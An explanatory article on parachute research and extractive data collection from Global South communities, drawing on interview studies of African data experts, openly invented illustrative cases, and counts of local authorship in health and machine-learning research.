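# Parachute research and extractive data collection from Global South communities in machine learning

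## What is parachute research, and what form does it take in machine learning?

Parachute research is research in which outsiders take data from a community and publish or build with it without crediting or involving local people. It is also called helicopter research or, often among field scientists, "parachute science". The outsiders typically work for a university, charity or company in the Global North (the richer and mostly formerly colonising countries), while the community typically lives in the Global South (the poorer and mostly formerly colonised ones). Critics in medicine and biology used these names for scientists who flew in, collected samples and flew home. In machine learning, where programs learn patterns from large collections of examples, researchers can do this without travelling, because someone else has often already put the data online.

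*Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues, 2021), an interview study with African data experts, raises the three identifying features of parachute research in a warning about open data. First, researchers in the North can publish on data from the South without acknowledging the data collectors, who gather, record, transcribe or label it locally, or the data subjects, whom it describes or whose voices, images and texts it contains. Second, they can publish without understanding the setting that produced the data. Third, the source community, meaning the group the data came from, such as the speakers of a language, gets a reduced share of the benefit. A project may fail to give credit but still benefit the community, or the reverse, so the label fits some cases better than others.

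Extractive data collection is a broader term for any data gathering that gives the collector control and most of the benefit, even if no foreigner is involved and nothing is published. In a guest post for a blog of the journal publisher PLOS, Tekola observes that academics who discuss unethical international research tend to focus on helicopter research. A collaboration with local authors on every paper can still be extractive if the foreign partner keeps the data and decides what happens to it.

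### A term from medicine and fieldwork

In *Moving to research partnerships in developing countries*, a *BMJ* article, Costello and Zumla (2000) wrote that much foreign-led research in poorer countries was still "semicolonial". They wanted to phase out "annexed site" research, which expatriates lead, in favour of projects under national leadership. Finau, Finau and ‘Ofanoa, writing about health research in Tonga, attacked the "mosquito scientists" and "parachute consultants" who prospected for data among Pacific peoples.

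The Ebola and Zika outbreaks brought the complaint to a wider public. NPR's *Scientists Say It's Time To End 'Parachute Research'* (2016) described scientists from wealthy nations who collected specimens during an outbreak, took them home to analyse and sometimes shared nothing for months. Some held back because they wanted to publish and medical journals prefer exclusives, others because they hoped to profit from a treatment. The head of Brazil's Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, a public medical research institute, told NPR that Brazilians call this "bio-piracy". Brazil was then writing new rules for sending samples abroad, and some researchers were reportedly stuck waiting for them.

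Two years later the journal *The Lancet Global Health* ran an editorial against "parachutes and parasites". Smith (2018) replied in a letter, *Parasitic and parachute research in global health*, which welcomed the attention but objected that a debate about authorship criteria would miss most of the problem. Power also lies in choosing the questions, financing the work and interpreting the data. These are far harder for a journal to assess than the number of local authors.

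Field scientists describe much the same conduct. In *Ten simple rules for Global North researchers to stop perpetuating helicopter research*, Haelewaters, Hofmann and Romero-Olivares (2021) write about round trips to collect material, during which local scientists guide, translate and identify organisms, often for little or no reward. Definitions differ on geography. In *Closing the parachute and opening the umbrella*, Laumann, Hoad and colleagues (2025) gather four from the literature, two of which specify researchers from richer places working in poorer ones. They drop that condition, saying that anyone can do parachute science, including in their own country, and that good intentions do not undo the damage. They are a group from across the Global North and say they would welcome a similar paper from the South. In *Helicopter research*, two Ghanaian physicians, Nguah and Lartey (2024),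 likewise extend the term to unequal partnerships within a single country.

In May 2022 the journal *Nature* announced a policy against helicopter research. Lougheed (2022), in a summary in *Good to Know*, describes this as studies that researchers from high-income settings conduct with groups in lower-income settings without including members of those groups in the work. This definition covers who takes part but not what the community gets back, so a team could include community members and avoid the label while still giving the community little benefit.

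The same policy dealt with a separate wrong called ethics dumping, which means moving research that would fail an ethical review at home to a country with weaker oversight. The Biologist's *What is ethics dumping?* credits the European Commission with coining the phrase and treats helicopter research as one of the ways ethics dumping comes about. But each can occur without the other. A drug trial too dangerous for approval in Paris is still ethics dumping if local doctors co-author the paper, and a harmless household survey that any review board would pass can still be parachute research.

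Ordinary reuse of shared data is harder to distinguish from parachute research, since it too involves strangers analysing data that other people gathered. For *Data reuse in global health*, Waithira, Kestelyn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people with experience of clinical research data from low- and middle-income countries. One analyst in South Africa described a study of malnutrition and treatment outcomes in over 11,000 children that would have been impossible without pooling records from across the continent. A senior researcher in Thailand asked whether people who boast of using data from millions of patients had thought about "what comes back to us". An American funder had no patience with such reluctance, and said that researchers hold on to data because they think they own it and should let others look once they have published.

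The funder's argument about public money has some merit, and a rule that treated all reuse as theft would have stopped the malnutrition study. The interviewees praised reuse that, unlike parachute research, included the people who supplied the data in shaping the question, interpreting the findings and writing the paper.

### How a dataset is made, and what drops out on the way

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples that a program can read. A speech dataset, for instance, pairs recordings with written transcripts. Making and using a dataset takes roughly six steps, and credit, context or control can be lost at each.

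Collecting data for a small language usually means going out to record speakers. For the large language models behind chatbots, developers mostly copy material from the web, and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) notes that such systems take in text, images, code and audio, often without explicit consent. People who are not asked cannot refuse, so they can lose control of their data as soon as it is collected. Those who collect the data can also lose credit for their work. Abebe and colleagues quote the anthropologist Crystal Biruk on demographic surveys in Malawi, where the fieldworkers had the largest effect on the data but the researchers treated them as menial and replaceable labour.

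When engineers clean data, they remove duplicates, repair formats and discard fields they do not need. Abebe and colleagues point out that this can erase information about where the data came from and why it is structured as it is. They borrow Yanni Loukissas's suggestion that people should think of "data settings" instead of datasets. In health research, analysts fill these gaps by writing to the original investigators, because the context was often never published. One person whom Waithira and colleagues interviewed spent 80% of their time on curation before any analysis could begin. An engineer combining a hundred datasets is unlikely to contact the investigators behind each one.

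**Labelling.** Workers label data with the answers that the program should learn, such as a transcript, the name of an object in a photograph, or a tag for hate speech. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) traces 17 firms that do this work across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mainly for clients in North America and Europe. Outsourcing companies act as intermediaries between workers and clients, and industry secrecy has hidden the supply chain. Clients generally receive the labels without the labellers' names. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), summarising work by Chan and colleagues, adds that labelling offers people in the Global South little chance of advancement.

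Whoever holds the legal rights to a dataset chooses its licence, which sets out what others may do with the data. The people in the recordings rarely make that choice. An open licence is a standard public permission that gives everyone the same right to copy and reuse a work. One common open licence, CC BY, requires users to credit the creator, while another, CC0, requires no credit. The legal creator is often the university or company that ran the project, so even a scrupulous user may never name a speaker.

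Once the owner releases the files on a public site, strangers can make copies that nobody can reliably recall. A community has to find those copies before it can demand their deletion. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents Indigenous languages of North America, bans unauthorised data mining. According to *IKTRACE* (2026), a study of how academic literature represents Indigenous knowledge, the project once demanded that AI repositories delete material improperly taken from it.

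During training, a program runs through the examples many times and adjusts its parameters, often billions of numbers, until its output fits the examples well. The finished model consists of those numbers and contains no list of the people whose speech or writing shaped them.

### What changes when nobody has to travel

A visiting scientist needs a visa, usually a guide and sometimes a research permit, and someone local can refuse or bargain over each of these, but no one local has that chance when a researcher downloads data. *Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022), a collection of cases from the Alan Turing Institute, therefore lists parachute research among the risks of open data where safeguards for data workers are missing. It uses "data workers" to mean data subjects as well as the people who collect and document the data.

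Older rules on parachute research tend to assume that researchers travel. The *Author Policy* of eLife, a life-sciences journal, addresses parachute science by letting editors ask for a form on inclusion when authors have travelled to another country for research, used samples from one, involved Indigenous peoples or their lands, or studied cultural artefacts. This list doesn't plainly cover a team in Zurich that downloads Swahili recordings, though editors can request the form in other cases.

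The second difference is that developers combine several public datasets when one is too small. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes the resulting "Frankenstein datasets" as difficult to audit and prone to misleading assumptions about what a label means. Laumann and colleagues worry that data from Indigenous communities can end up in large combined repositories without attribution or context. People who use the combined data may not know that the community exists.

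Readers of a parachute paper can see from its author list and methods section who is absent and where the samples came from, but a product built on a machine learning model may have neither. Deleting a recording from the dataset does not change models already trained on it, and an outsider with access only to the finished product usually cannot tell whether a particular recording was used.

The older form of parachute research still exists. Machine-learning researchers also run joint projects on the ground, and *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) raises the possibility that the Southern partner supplies data and access to the community while the Northern partner keeps control of publication and credit. The study mentions this as a caution when discussing its own limitations. Most of its participants came from the Global North, and it did not measure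 how often this happens.

In an invented example, a university in a West African country records about 200 hours of speech from 400 speakers of a regional language. Students from the region run the sessions and write the transcripts. They also note each speaker's district, because the coastal and inland dialects differ. The university releases the dataset under CC BY. A European company downloads it, drops the district column because its other datasets have none, merges the recordings with speech in 60 more languages and trains a speech recogniser. It then sells the recogniser to banks, including some in the West African country.

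This case has all three marks of parachute research, though the first only in part. The company credits the university in a long licence file but doesn't name any student or speaker. It also lost the data's setting by dropping the district labels, so its engineers cannot see that the product gets inland callers' words wrong more often than coastal callers'. The speakers received a small fee on the day but do not benefit from the sales. Nobody broke the licence, and most people would call the same download ordinary reuse if the company had kept the district labels, paid the students to test the product and given the community free use of it.

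### Data colonialism

Data colonialism is the argument that taking data from less powerful peoples continues the colonial taking of land, labour and resources. Abebe and colleagues make this argument about Africa, citing co-author Abeba Birhane's essay on the algorithmic colonisation of the continent and legal writer Danielle Coleman's article on a new scramble for Africa through user data. They write that Western companies such as Amazon, Google, Facebook and Uber control a significant proportion of Africa's digital infrastructure. They also see the colonial powers' justification that they were "educating the uneducated" repeated in technology companies' promises to help "the unbanked" and connect "the unconnected".

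Other writers use the term more narrowly. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* applies it to developers who extract cultural and linguistic resources from the Global South without local governance or giving anything in return. *IKTRACE* uses it for outsiders who profit from Indigenous knowledge while the community has no control over it.

The comparison is weak in one obvious respect, which is that copying a recording leaves the speakers with their language and the original file, whereas a settler who took a field deprived its owner of it. Its proponents can reply that colonial rule took more than land. Abebe and colleagues describe it as domination through control of a people's social and economic affairs, and outsiders who obtain a copy can also gain control. On this reading, data colonialism is a claim about who holds power across many projects and years. One can object to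 parachute research, which is something a particular team does, without accepting that larger claim.

### The dispute over "Global South"

Many people who study these problems dislike the term "Global South." *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025) gives its usual definition as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. People often use it for more than 70 countries. The two researchers interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners, mostly from universities and nonprofits, and concluded that the term tends to suggest sameness, underdevelopment and technological illiteracy. One South African interviewee remarked that China, which builds internet cables in Africa, shares the label with South Africa, yet "their Global South and our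 Global South" differ.

Many of the interviewees use "Global South" anyway. An Ethiopian researcher in Europe said that the term gave him a much better chance of getting Westerners' attention, and others felt pressure from funders and publishers to use it. The term can also draw attention to a shared colonial history. Some writers treat it as a lens on exploitation anywhere, which would include the Algonquian case despite its location. Radiya-Dixit and Christin doubt that a substitute such as "Majority World" would help for long, since it could pick up the same stereotypes. They recommend naming the region, country or community. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how most readers understand the phrase, but the advice holds regardless, because a finding about Zambian health research may have little bearing on Brazil.

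Here, "Global North" and "Global South" are only shorthand for a broad difference in wealth and colonial history, and they hide large differences within each group. When evidence concerns one country or language, the name of that country or language describes the scope of the evidence more accurately than either label.

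## What did African data experts report about how their data is used?

In 2021 Abebe and colleagues raised the complaint about parachute research at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing. They asked who benefits from data sharing in Africa and objected that people outside the continent dominated the discussion. These outsiders tended to blame the shortage of shared African data on a lack of education, training and technology. The team calls this a deficit narrative, an account that reduces a group to its problems and leaves out its strengths and capacity to decide things for itself.

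Bangani and Moyo, whose survey Abebe and colleagues cite, found that only 19.4% of South African researchers were sharing their research data. The researchers' reasons for not sharing included fear of misuse as well as a lack of resources. A donor can buy servers for researchers who lack them, but that would not address the fear of misuse.

### From interviews to stories

The team interviewed ten African data experts from universities, governments, startups and think tanks. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepared open questions and followed up on the answers. The researchers transcribed the recordings, picked out common themes and removed anything that might identify a person, institution or community. They used the remaining material to write "personas", short fictional episodes set in made-up countries. Each persona contains two or three problems that had each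 come up in at least three interviews. The team also drew on its own experience of working with African data.

Although quotations are more usual, the team left them out, mainly to protect the interviewees, some of whom might have faced retaliation. This risk is plausible because few researchers in sub-Saharan Africa work with large datasets (Brown, Chabilall and colleagues, 2024, *Trust as moral currency*), so a remark about one ministry's health records could identify the speaker.

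Stories also suited the argument made by Abebe and colleagues, who complain that Northern research methods often class local ways of establishing knowledge as invalid. They point to Africa's oral philosophical traditions and to South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which admitted songs and poems into its official process. On the project's web page, EAAMO Bridges' *Data and the Global South*, the team describes a plan to turn the stories into teaching cards that teachers, UN agencies and technology companies could read before starting a project. The team admits that its stories "convey and conceal truths at the same time".

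### Three invented cases

DrinkUS West, a European charity, hopes to bring clean water to the yetet'ebek'e, a community in the country of Buranda. Its staff ask residents about their income, children, phones and water use. They pay each person about $5 for half an hour, which may be trivial to the charity but is significant locally, and record names, addresses and phone numbers for future contact. The health ministry supplies a decade of national statistics. The charity then publishes its analysis at a top conference on data science for social good. It consulted the community in a few early meetings but little afterward, assuming that better water was a fair return for the data.

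The next story follows doctoral students in Nova Africa. One of them, from a country called Bozatta, wants to test soil so that farmers can choose better fertiliser, but the farmers won't cooperate. After months she learns that they already have soil data, which they use to organise among themselves. They fear that the government would use any data they shared to claim their land, because Black Nova Africans lost land on a large scale under an earlier apartheid regime. Another student is collecting accounts of gender-based violence, which the government does not track. Several participants become upset and ask to stop. An officemate tells her that people there expect foreigners to steal from them, whether it's data or something else.

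The foreigners in this story are African scholars, and Abebe and colleagues use it to object to discussions that treat Africa as a single place and every dispute as one between North and South. They trace much of the suspicion to colonial rule and the divisions it left, but they also mention simpler obstacles, such as the continent's more than 1,500 languages. The distrust also harms local people, because the violence goes on uncounted.

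In the last story, a researcher in Wolonda wins a two-year grant from a large Northern foundation to help livestock farmers reach mainstream markets. His team collects genomic data on crops and animals, along with the farms' business records. Nobody has settled how to store the data, whether third parties may have it, or what happens to it when the grant ends. The farmers are wary, even though the team knows local customs, but they gradually relent. Members of the team then start a company based on the dataset, which is now held at a university in the foundation's home country. The farmers who supplied the data stop trusting the researcher, who expects to recruit others elsewhere. Since he works in Wolonda with a local team, this is closer to extractive data collection than to parachute research, though the data still ends up abroad.

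### How a published average can expose a whole group

DrinkUS put the yetet'ebek'e at risk, even without naming anyone, by publishing predictions of which places faced water-related disease. Many of the people living in those places belonged to marginalised ethnic groups.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a district has 1,000 households, nearly all of them yetet'ebek'e, and 200 answer the survey. The charity combines their answers with the ministry's statistics and works out that 80 of the 200 are at high risk of disease. It deletes the names and publishes a single figure for the district, 40%. Anyone familiar with the region knows that nearly everyone in the district is yetet'ebek'e, so an employer who reads the figure can turn away every yetet'ebek'e applicant as a likely source of infection, including people from the 800 households that didn't answer the survey.

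Withdrawing from the survey would not help either. If one household pulled out, the figure would move to 39.7% if that household was among the 80, or to 40.2% if it was not. More sophisticated protections have the same limitation. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise so that removing one person's record hardly changes the published results, but it is designed to hide the person while keeping the overall figure useful.

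The charity in the story also passed survey data to government officials, including predictions about respondents' health, a familiar kind of breach that ordinary confidentiality rules are meant to prevent. The 40% figure raises a question of group privacy, the idea that a group may have an interest in controlling information about itself even when no member can be identified. Abebe and colleagues write that many African communities value collective identity and may regard sharing aggregate information about them as a violation.

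Others had raised the idea earlier. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) observe in *Group Privacy* that data analysis usually targets types of people, and that any particular individual is incidental. Earlier thinking had treated a group's privacy as the sum of its members' separate interests. The editors ask whether a group can have a privacy of its own ("its" privacy rather than "their" privacy), and their contributors disagree even on which groups should count. Taylor (2016) adds in *Safety in Numbers* that big data stays usable for a long time and moves from one use to another, so the people who approve a release cannot foresee all the risks.

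One of the health researchers interviewed for *Data as scientific currency* (Chabilall, Brown and colleagues, 2024) wondered how to anonymise a dataset so that it would not single out a community. Otherwise, the researcher said, "the data becomes a danger to the community". A possible example is the Eyes on Darfur campaign, which in 2007 published satellite images of villages in the Sudanese war zone to help the humanitarian response. A later analysis, reported in a UNICEF (2020) brief on group data, found that militants were more likely to attack the monitored villages, although the images contained no personal information. This comparison does not by itself prove that the monitoring caused the attacks, because such a campaign would naturally watch villages already in danger.

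However, it is hard to write a rule that protects group privacy. An engineer deciding where to drill a well needs the same district figure that could stigmatise the district's residents, and a national average would protect them but wouldn't help the engineer. DrinkUS could have asked the yetet'ebek'e what to publish, in how much detail and for whom. But members of a community disagree with each other, and UNICEF notes that it is often unclear who can speak for a group or seek redress on its behalf.

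### Power, trust and context

Abebe and colleagues attribute the problems in their stories to unequal power, a failure to invest in trust, and disregard for context and local knowledge. They compare the people involved in data sharing to an iceberg. Those with the most say are at the top, and the communities that supply the data are part of the hidden mass that supports them. Nearly all the interviewees agreed that much remained to be done to consider the interests and norms of people below the waterline.

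Unequal power often starts with funding. In Zambia, according to work the team cites, up to 90% of the funding for health research comes from outside the country, which leaves Zambian researchers little room to bargain. Some African scientists therefore see the rules on data sharing as part of the problem. In *Genomic Data Sharing*, some participants called data sharing a form of "ethical imperialism", citing unequal access to the shared data and an unfair division of the benefits. The team's examples show more levels of power than the two in the iceberg. The livestock researcher depends on his funder but has power over the farmers, and similar inequalities exist between managers and analysts, and between data collectors and the people they question.

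Someone may give sensitive information to a researcher they know but have no reason to trust whoever gets the file next. Abebe and colleagues suggest that trust matters a good deal for biomedical data and less for environmental data, using soil as their example of low-risk data. But their own story about soil data suggests that environmental data can be sensitive too, because a nitrogen measurement that is harmless in one place can threaten a family's land in another. The type of data is therefore a poor guide to its sensitivity.

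*Biobanking across Africa*, a paper on collections of biological samples, rejects explanations of this kind of distrust that go no further than myth or illiteracy. Colonial medical campaigns often forced people to be examined and treated, sometimes under threat of violence, and exposure to those campaigns is linked to lower vaccination rates generations later.

Disregard for context explains some of what the other two causes do not. The DrinkUS staff meant well and checked their questionnaire carefully, but they had not found out that the yetet'ebek'e might think of privacy as something a community has. They might have learned this through more conversation, though not by being more scrupulous.

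### What ten interviews can establish

The study is good evidence that these problems exist and recur, since the three-interview rule excludes complaints raised by only one person. It does not show how common a problem is, because the researchers chose a small sample, and three out of ten interviewees cannot be read as 30% of African data experts. Ten people also cannot represent 54 countries, and the paper gives their kinds of employer but not their nationalities.

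Because the stories are fictional, readers cannot tell which details came from interviews, the authors' own experience or the needs of the plot. The rule applied only to single problems, so perhaps no interviewee described the combination of problems in a given story. The stories also contain no quotations, so readers cannot check how the team interpreted what it heard. The sequence of events in the livestock story therefore shows how a research dataset could become a company, but it should not be cited as an actual case.

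A more awkward limitation is that the interviewees were professionals. The paper argues for putting the people at the bottom of the iceberg first, but its evidence about farmers and survey respondents comes from experts who work with data about them, and some of those experts are presumably above the waterline.

The small number of interviews matters less for listing problems. Brown and colleagues found that answers were becoming repetitive by the end of 16 interviews, each with a researcher from a different African country, so ten interviews could plausibly have covered most of the main themes. But 13 of those 16 countries were English-speaking, and all the researchers worked in health, so the repetition may partly reflect who was interviewed.

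### What later studies have added

Those 16 interviews, conducted in 2022 and 2023, provide some of the direct testimony that the personas lack. Chabilall and colleagues quote a bioinformatician on "helicopter research" in which African scientists "are only used to collect data or to collect samples". Another researcher had attended a conference in Cape Town where speakers presented data from Malawi and Uganda without acknowledging the researchers there. A third had promised a community a share of any profits, then realised that somebody who was not party to the promise might later reuse the data to develop a product. The livestock story involves a similar problem, but in this case it was the researcher who worried about it.

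The interviews also partly support the deficit narrative. Interviewees described corrupted storage devices, expensive cloud accounts and colleagues without computer skills. These shortages make exploitation easier, since a team that takes a year to analyse its own data is likely to lose out to one that needs a month. Researchers call this "scooping". Chabilall and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers in poorer countries feared being scooped by local competitors as well as foreign ones.

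The charity DrinkUS is rich and well connected, but many community organisations are not. *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked for non-profits, international organisations and government services on 14 AI projects meant to do good. The technology teams got data, interesting problems and a claim to real-world impact, while the organisations often saw their own goals pushed aside. Only two of the projects had been deployed, though some were still running. Many interviewees continued to believe in their project's potential even after its aims had shrunk.

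*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* describes the same relationship from the researchers' side. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in 2025, and 15 of the 38 projects they examined were in the Global South. One researcher said that partner organisations are suspicious because they feel "you just come and get a paper, and then you're gone". The interviews also help to explain why researchers leave. Universities reward frequent, technically novel papers, and a doctoral student can spend months on engineering for a partner without producing one. On a wildlife project, a senior official loved the idea of AI, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns. These problems can arise without bad intentions, which suggests that appeals to researchers' consciences will have limited effect.

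Researchers can use a community's trust to extract data from it. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) reports a survey of 81 people working on language technology for languages with little data. Commercial labelling platforms have few speakers of these languages, so researchers turn to personal contacts and volunteer communities. More than 67% of respondents said that at least once they had not received proper credit, such as payment for a long labelling task or a part in writing the paper. Some had joined because they were led to expect a professional benefit. Respondents chose to answer and their languages included Welsh, so the figure does not measure how common this is in the Global South. The survey still shows that researchers need to agree terms with contributors even when they have a warm relationship with the community.

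Two recent projects tried to share control from the start. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) studies a project that collected data about the world's dishes. Local ambassadors ran the project's WhatsApp groups in their own regions' languages and decided how to moderate them. The ambassadors already had the contributors' trust and, like them, hoped for African leadership in machine learning. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, a union of African data workers and the organisation PersonalData.IO met weekly for seven months, agreed on the budget and wrote the consent form together. DrinkUS could have offered the yetet'ebek'e a similar arrangement before it started asking questions.

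## How often are local researchers left out?

Researchers measure how often foreign teams publish a country's data without local colleagues by gathering papers that use data from that country and checking where each author works. They count anyone at an institution in the country as a local author. The simplest measure is the share of papers with no local author, which some health researchers call "authorship parasitism". A stricter measure is the share with a local author in first or last place. In medicine, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who directed it.

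Most of the counts come from health research. Counting is fairly easy there because PubMed, a US government database of biomedical papers, has indexed authors' affiliations since 2014.

### Working out one figure

In *Where there is no local author*, Rees, Ali and colleagues (2021) searched PubMed for original research done in the 49 countries of sub-Saharan Africa and published from 2014 to 2018, and found 32,061 papers. They used a program to identify from each record which country the study was about and where each author was based. In a sample the team checked by hand, the program was right more than 99% of the time.

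In 4,754 of the 32,061 papers (14.8%), no author worked in the country studied.

The share of papers with no local author varied widely by country. It was 75.1% for Somalia (175 of 233 papers) and 7.3% for South Africa (404 of 5,554), although South Africa still had more than twice as many such papers. Of the 2,550 papers covering several countries, 946 (37%) had no local author, compared with about 13% of the rest, even though an author from any one of the countries would have counted as local. A quarter of the papers with fewer than five authors had no local author, compared with under 7% of those with the longest author lists. A long list has more room for a local colleague, but Rees and colleagues also suspect that some local authors are included for show.

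The share barely changed over the five years. Rees and colleagues mention an earlier study that found a share of 70% for papers from 1999 and 2000, and they call the fall since then dramatic. There may well have been a fall, but its size is uncertain because the two studies selected their papers differently.

### Why other counts give other answers

Local researchers seem to be left out much more often in cancer research. *Assessing patterns of authorship of low- and middle-income countries* (Payedimarri, Mouhssine and colleagues, 2025) examined 302 papers published between 2005 and 2022 from drug-company trials for breast, lung and colon cancer. All the trials had sites in middle-income countries, most often Russia, Brazil and China, and none had sites in low-income ones. No author came from a middle-income country in 109 (40%) of the 275 papers from trials that also had sites in rich countries,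 and in two of the 27 papers from trials run only in middle-income countries.

Payedimarri and colleagues take this gap as a sign that rich-country partners push the others off the author list. That is plausible, but the comparison group is small, at 27 papers, and a trial spread over dozens of countries has many more investigators competing for each place on the list. Their test was also lenient in one way, because a Russian author on a trial in Russia and India would count even if no Indian investigator was an author. Rees and colleagues' rule is lenient in the same way for studies of several countries, but a Kenyan author would not count on a study done only in Uganda.

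In *Authorship of Publications Supported by NCI-Funded Grants Involving Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Eldridge, Garton and colleagues (2024) followed 164 grants from the US National Cancer Institute and found that about half the resulting publications had no author from a low- or middle-income country. This figure could overstate the problem, because a grant that involves Tanzania, for example, may also pay for papers that use no Tanzanian data.

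The figures are lower in genetics. The review *Building local capacity for genomics research in Africa* covers a decade of papers on sub-Saharan populations, and fewer than one in ten lacked an author from the region. *Utilization of Oxford Nanopore Technology for human infectious disease detection and surveillance* (Bastug, Umar and colleagues, 2025) reviews African studies that used a small, fairly cheap DNA sequencer, and nearly all had an African author. Bastug and colleagues contrast their result with the 14.8%, which they mistakenly describe as a figure for all low- and middle-income countries. The comparison is also uneven because they accepted an author from anywhere in Africa.

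| Count | Papers | Who counts as local | No local author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees and colleagues | 32,061 on health in sub-Saharan Africa, 2014–2018 | Author in a country studied | 14.8% |
| *Building local capacity for genomics research in Africa* | 508 on genomics in sub-Saharan Africa, 2004–2013 | Author anywhere in the region | 8.9% |
| Bastug and colleagues | 93 on DNA sequencing in Africa, 2008–2024 | Author anywhere in Africa | 2% |
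| Payedimarri and colleagues | 275 from cancer trials in rich and middle-income countries, 2005–2022 | Author in any middle-income country | 40% |
| Eldridge and colleagues | Publications from 164 US cancer grants | Author in any low- or middle-income country | 51% |

These figures can't sensibly be averaged. The table suggests that the research setting matters a great deal, since the two cancer counts are the highest despite using the loosest definitions of "local".

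### Who leads the work

A study can have a local author without being led by a local researcher. The review *Ethical Principles and Practices in HIV Acquisition Research in Humanitarian Crises* includes 36 studies done in poorer countries. Of these, 33 had at least one author from a poorer country, but 24 had a first author based in a rich country and 28 had a last author based in one.

*Local and foreign authorship of maternal health interventional research* (Chersich, Blaauw and colleagues, 2016) is one of the larger counts of who leads research on poorer countries. It covers 2,292 maternal health papers from 2000 to 2012. Of the 1,876 that reported data gathered in those countries, 1,125 (60%) had a local first author. The share was about 80% in upper-middle-income countries and 46% in low-income ones. Locally led papers increased from 45 a year at the start of the period to 113 a year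 at the end, but their share stayed close to 60% throughout because foreign-led papers increased about as fast.

The funder seems to matter too. Researchers in rich countries led around two thirds of the studies funded by the US aid agency or the European Union, twice the proportion of those funded by the Wellcome Trust and the Rockefeller Foundation.

In orthopaedics, local researchers are left out more often when the research is about the poorest countries. *Evaluation of Low- and Middle-Income Country Authorship in the Global Orthopaedic Literature* (Young, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a first author from a low- or middle-income country on 1,412 of 1,573 papers (90%). Of the 52 papers about a single low-income country, only 23 (44%) had such a first author. The overall figure mostly reflects middle-income countries, which produced far more of the papers.

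*BMJ Global Health* published two more studies, both about Africa, on the same day. Research Professional News summarises them in *Continent is under-represented in authorship and rich-country collaborations worsen inequality*. One study covered 1,182 papers on infectious diseases from 1980 to 2016, though for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis it included only the last few years. Of these papers, 1,109 had an author at an African institution, 552 had an African first author and 458 had an African last author. African researchers were therefore first authors on 47% of all the papers, or 50% of those with any African author.

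The other study covered about 7,100 papers on health in sub-Saharan Africa from 2014 to 2016. According to Harvard Medical School, whose researchers led it, a local researcher's chance of being first or senior author falls drastically when the paper also has authors from rich countries and prominent universities. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a paper with only local authors must have a local first author. But the HIV and cancer counts suggest that local researchers often do not lead their fair share of the mixed papers.

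### Research done from a desk

Collecting blood samples or running a clinic requires people on the spot, and some of them become authors. Researchers can analyse existing data without local staff, and in health research the share of local authors is much lower in studies done that way. Chersich and colleagues found that researchers in poorer countries led only 44 of 147 modelling studies (30%) and 65 of 243 systematic reviews (27%) about poorer countries. These counts include lead researchers from any poorer country, even if it wasn't the one studied.

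*African based researchers’ output on models for the transmission dynamics*, a review of six decades of work on modelling infectious disease, looked for studies led from African institutions. It also found a significant number of studies that used African data, most of which had no author at an African institution.

The review *Climate change and health in the Sahel* shows that foreign researchers' habits also make a difference. Teams led from Europe included an African co-author on 20 of their 32 papers, compared with three of 26 for teams led from North America.

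Machine learning is more like this kind of research than like a clinical trial. If the same pattern holds there, the share of papers with no local author should be well above 14.8%, but that is an inference from a neighbouring field.

### What the machine-learning studies count

The closest thing to direct evidence is a review of AI in health care. *Challenges and solutions for transforming health ecosystems in low- and middle-income countries* (López, Rico-Olarte and colleagues, 2022) covers 129 studies that built or tested an AI system on data from poorer countries, mostly patient records and medical images. Of these studies, 64 had authors at US institutions and 25 had authors at British institutions.

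About half the studies had an American author, but anywhere from none to all of those 64 could also have had a local author. The American and British figures can't be added together, because a paper with authors from both countries is counted in each. López and colleagues do not report how many of the 129 studies had no author from the country that supplied the data, although they could probably have worked it out from the author lists they collected.

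*The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa* (Omotayo, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2024) covers about 63,000 papers from 2012 to 2022 on programs that interpret pictures and video. The team included only papers with at least one author at an African institution, so the study cannot show how many papers used African photographs without such an author. The team modelled the study on an earlier one of machine learning for health in Africa, which found 3,772 papers by the same rule and has the same limitation.

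Omotayo and colleagues also sampled about 45,000 papers from leading conferences and journals, without regard to geography. They paired each paper with each of its authors, and African institutions accounted for 0.06% of the pairs.

For a rough estimate, suppose that each paper has four authors, which makes 180,000 author-paper pairs, about 108 of them with African authors. Suppose also that one paper in a hundred uses African data, which makes 450 papers. Even if those 108 were all on different papers in this group, 342 of the papers (76%) would have no African author. Both assumptions are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If only one paper in 500 used African data, there would be 90 such papers, and each could have an African author.

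The team also listed 96 published African image datasets, again classifying them by the authors' institutions. The list therefore includes ZeroWaste, which consists of pictures of rubbish taken in the United States. The most cited dataset is Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos filmed at about 74 places around the world, some of them in Africa. The list would exclude a set of Ghanaian street scenes that a foreign company had filmed and published alone.

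Neither team counts machine-learning papers that use a country's data but have no local author, so neither has a figure comparable to the 14.8%. They also don't establish who builds the speech and text datasets for African, Asian and Latin American languages.

### What an author list cannot show

Affiliation is an imperfect measure of where researchers come from. Omotayo and colleagues describe their own team as including researchers from seven African countries, and their project belongs to Ro'ya, a grassroots group of African computer vision researchers. But the first author works in California and the last in Canada, so a count by affiliation would classify the paper as foreign-led. It would also count a British scientist posted to Malawi as Malawian. Rees and colleagues cite surveys in which affiliation matched country of origin fairly well, but these covered global health researchers,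 and African machine learning researchers may be more likely to work abroad.

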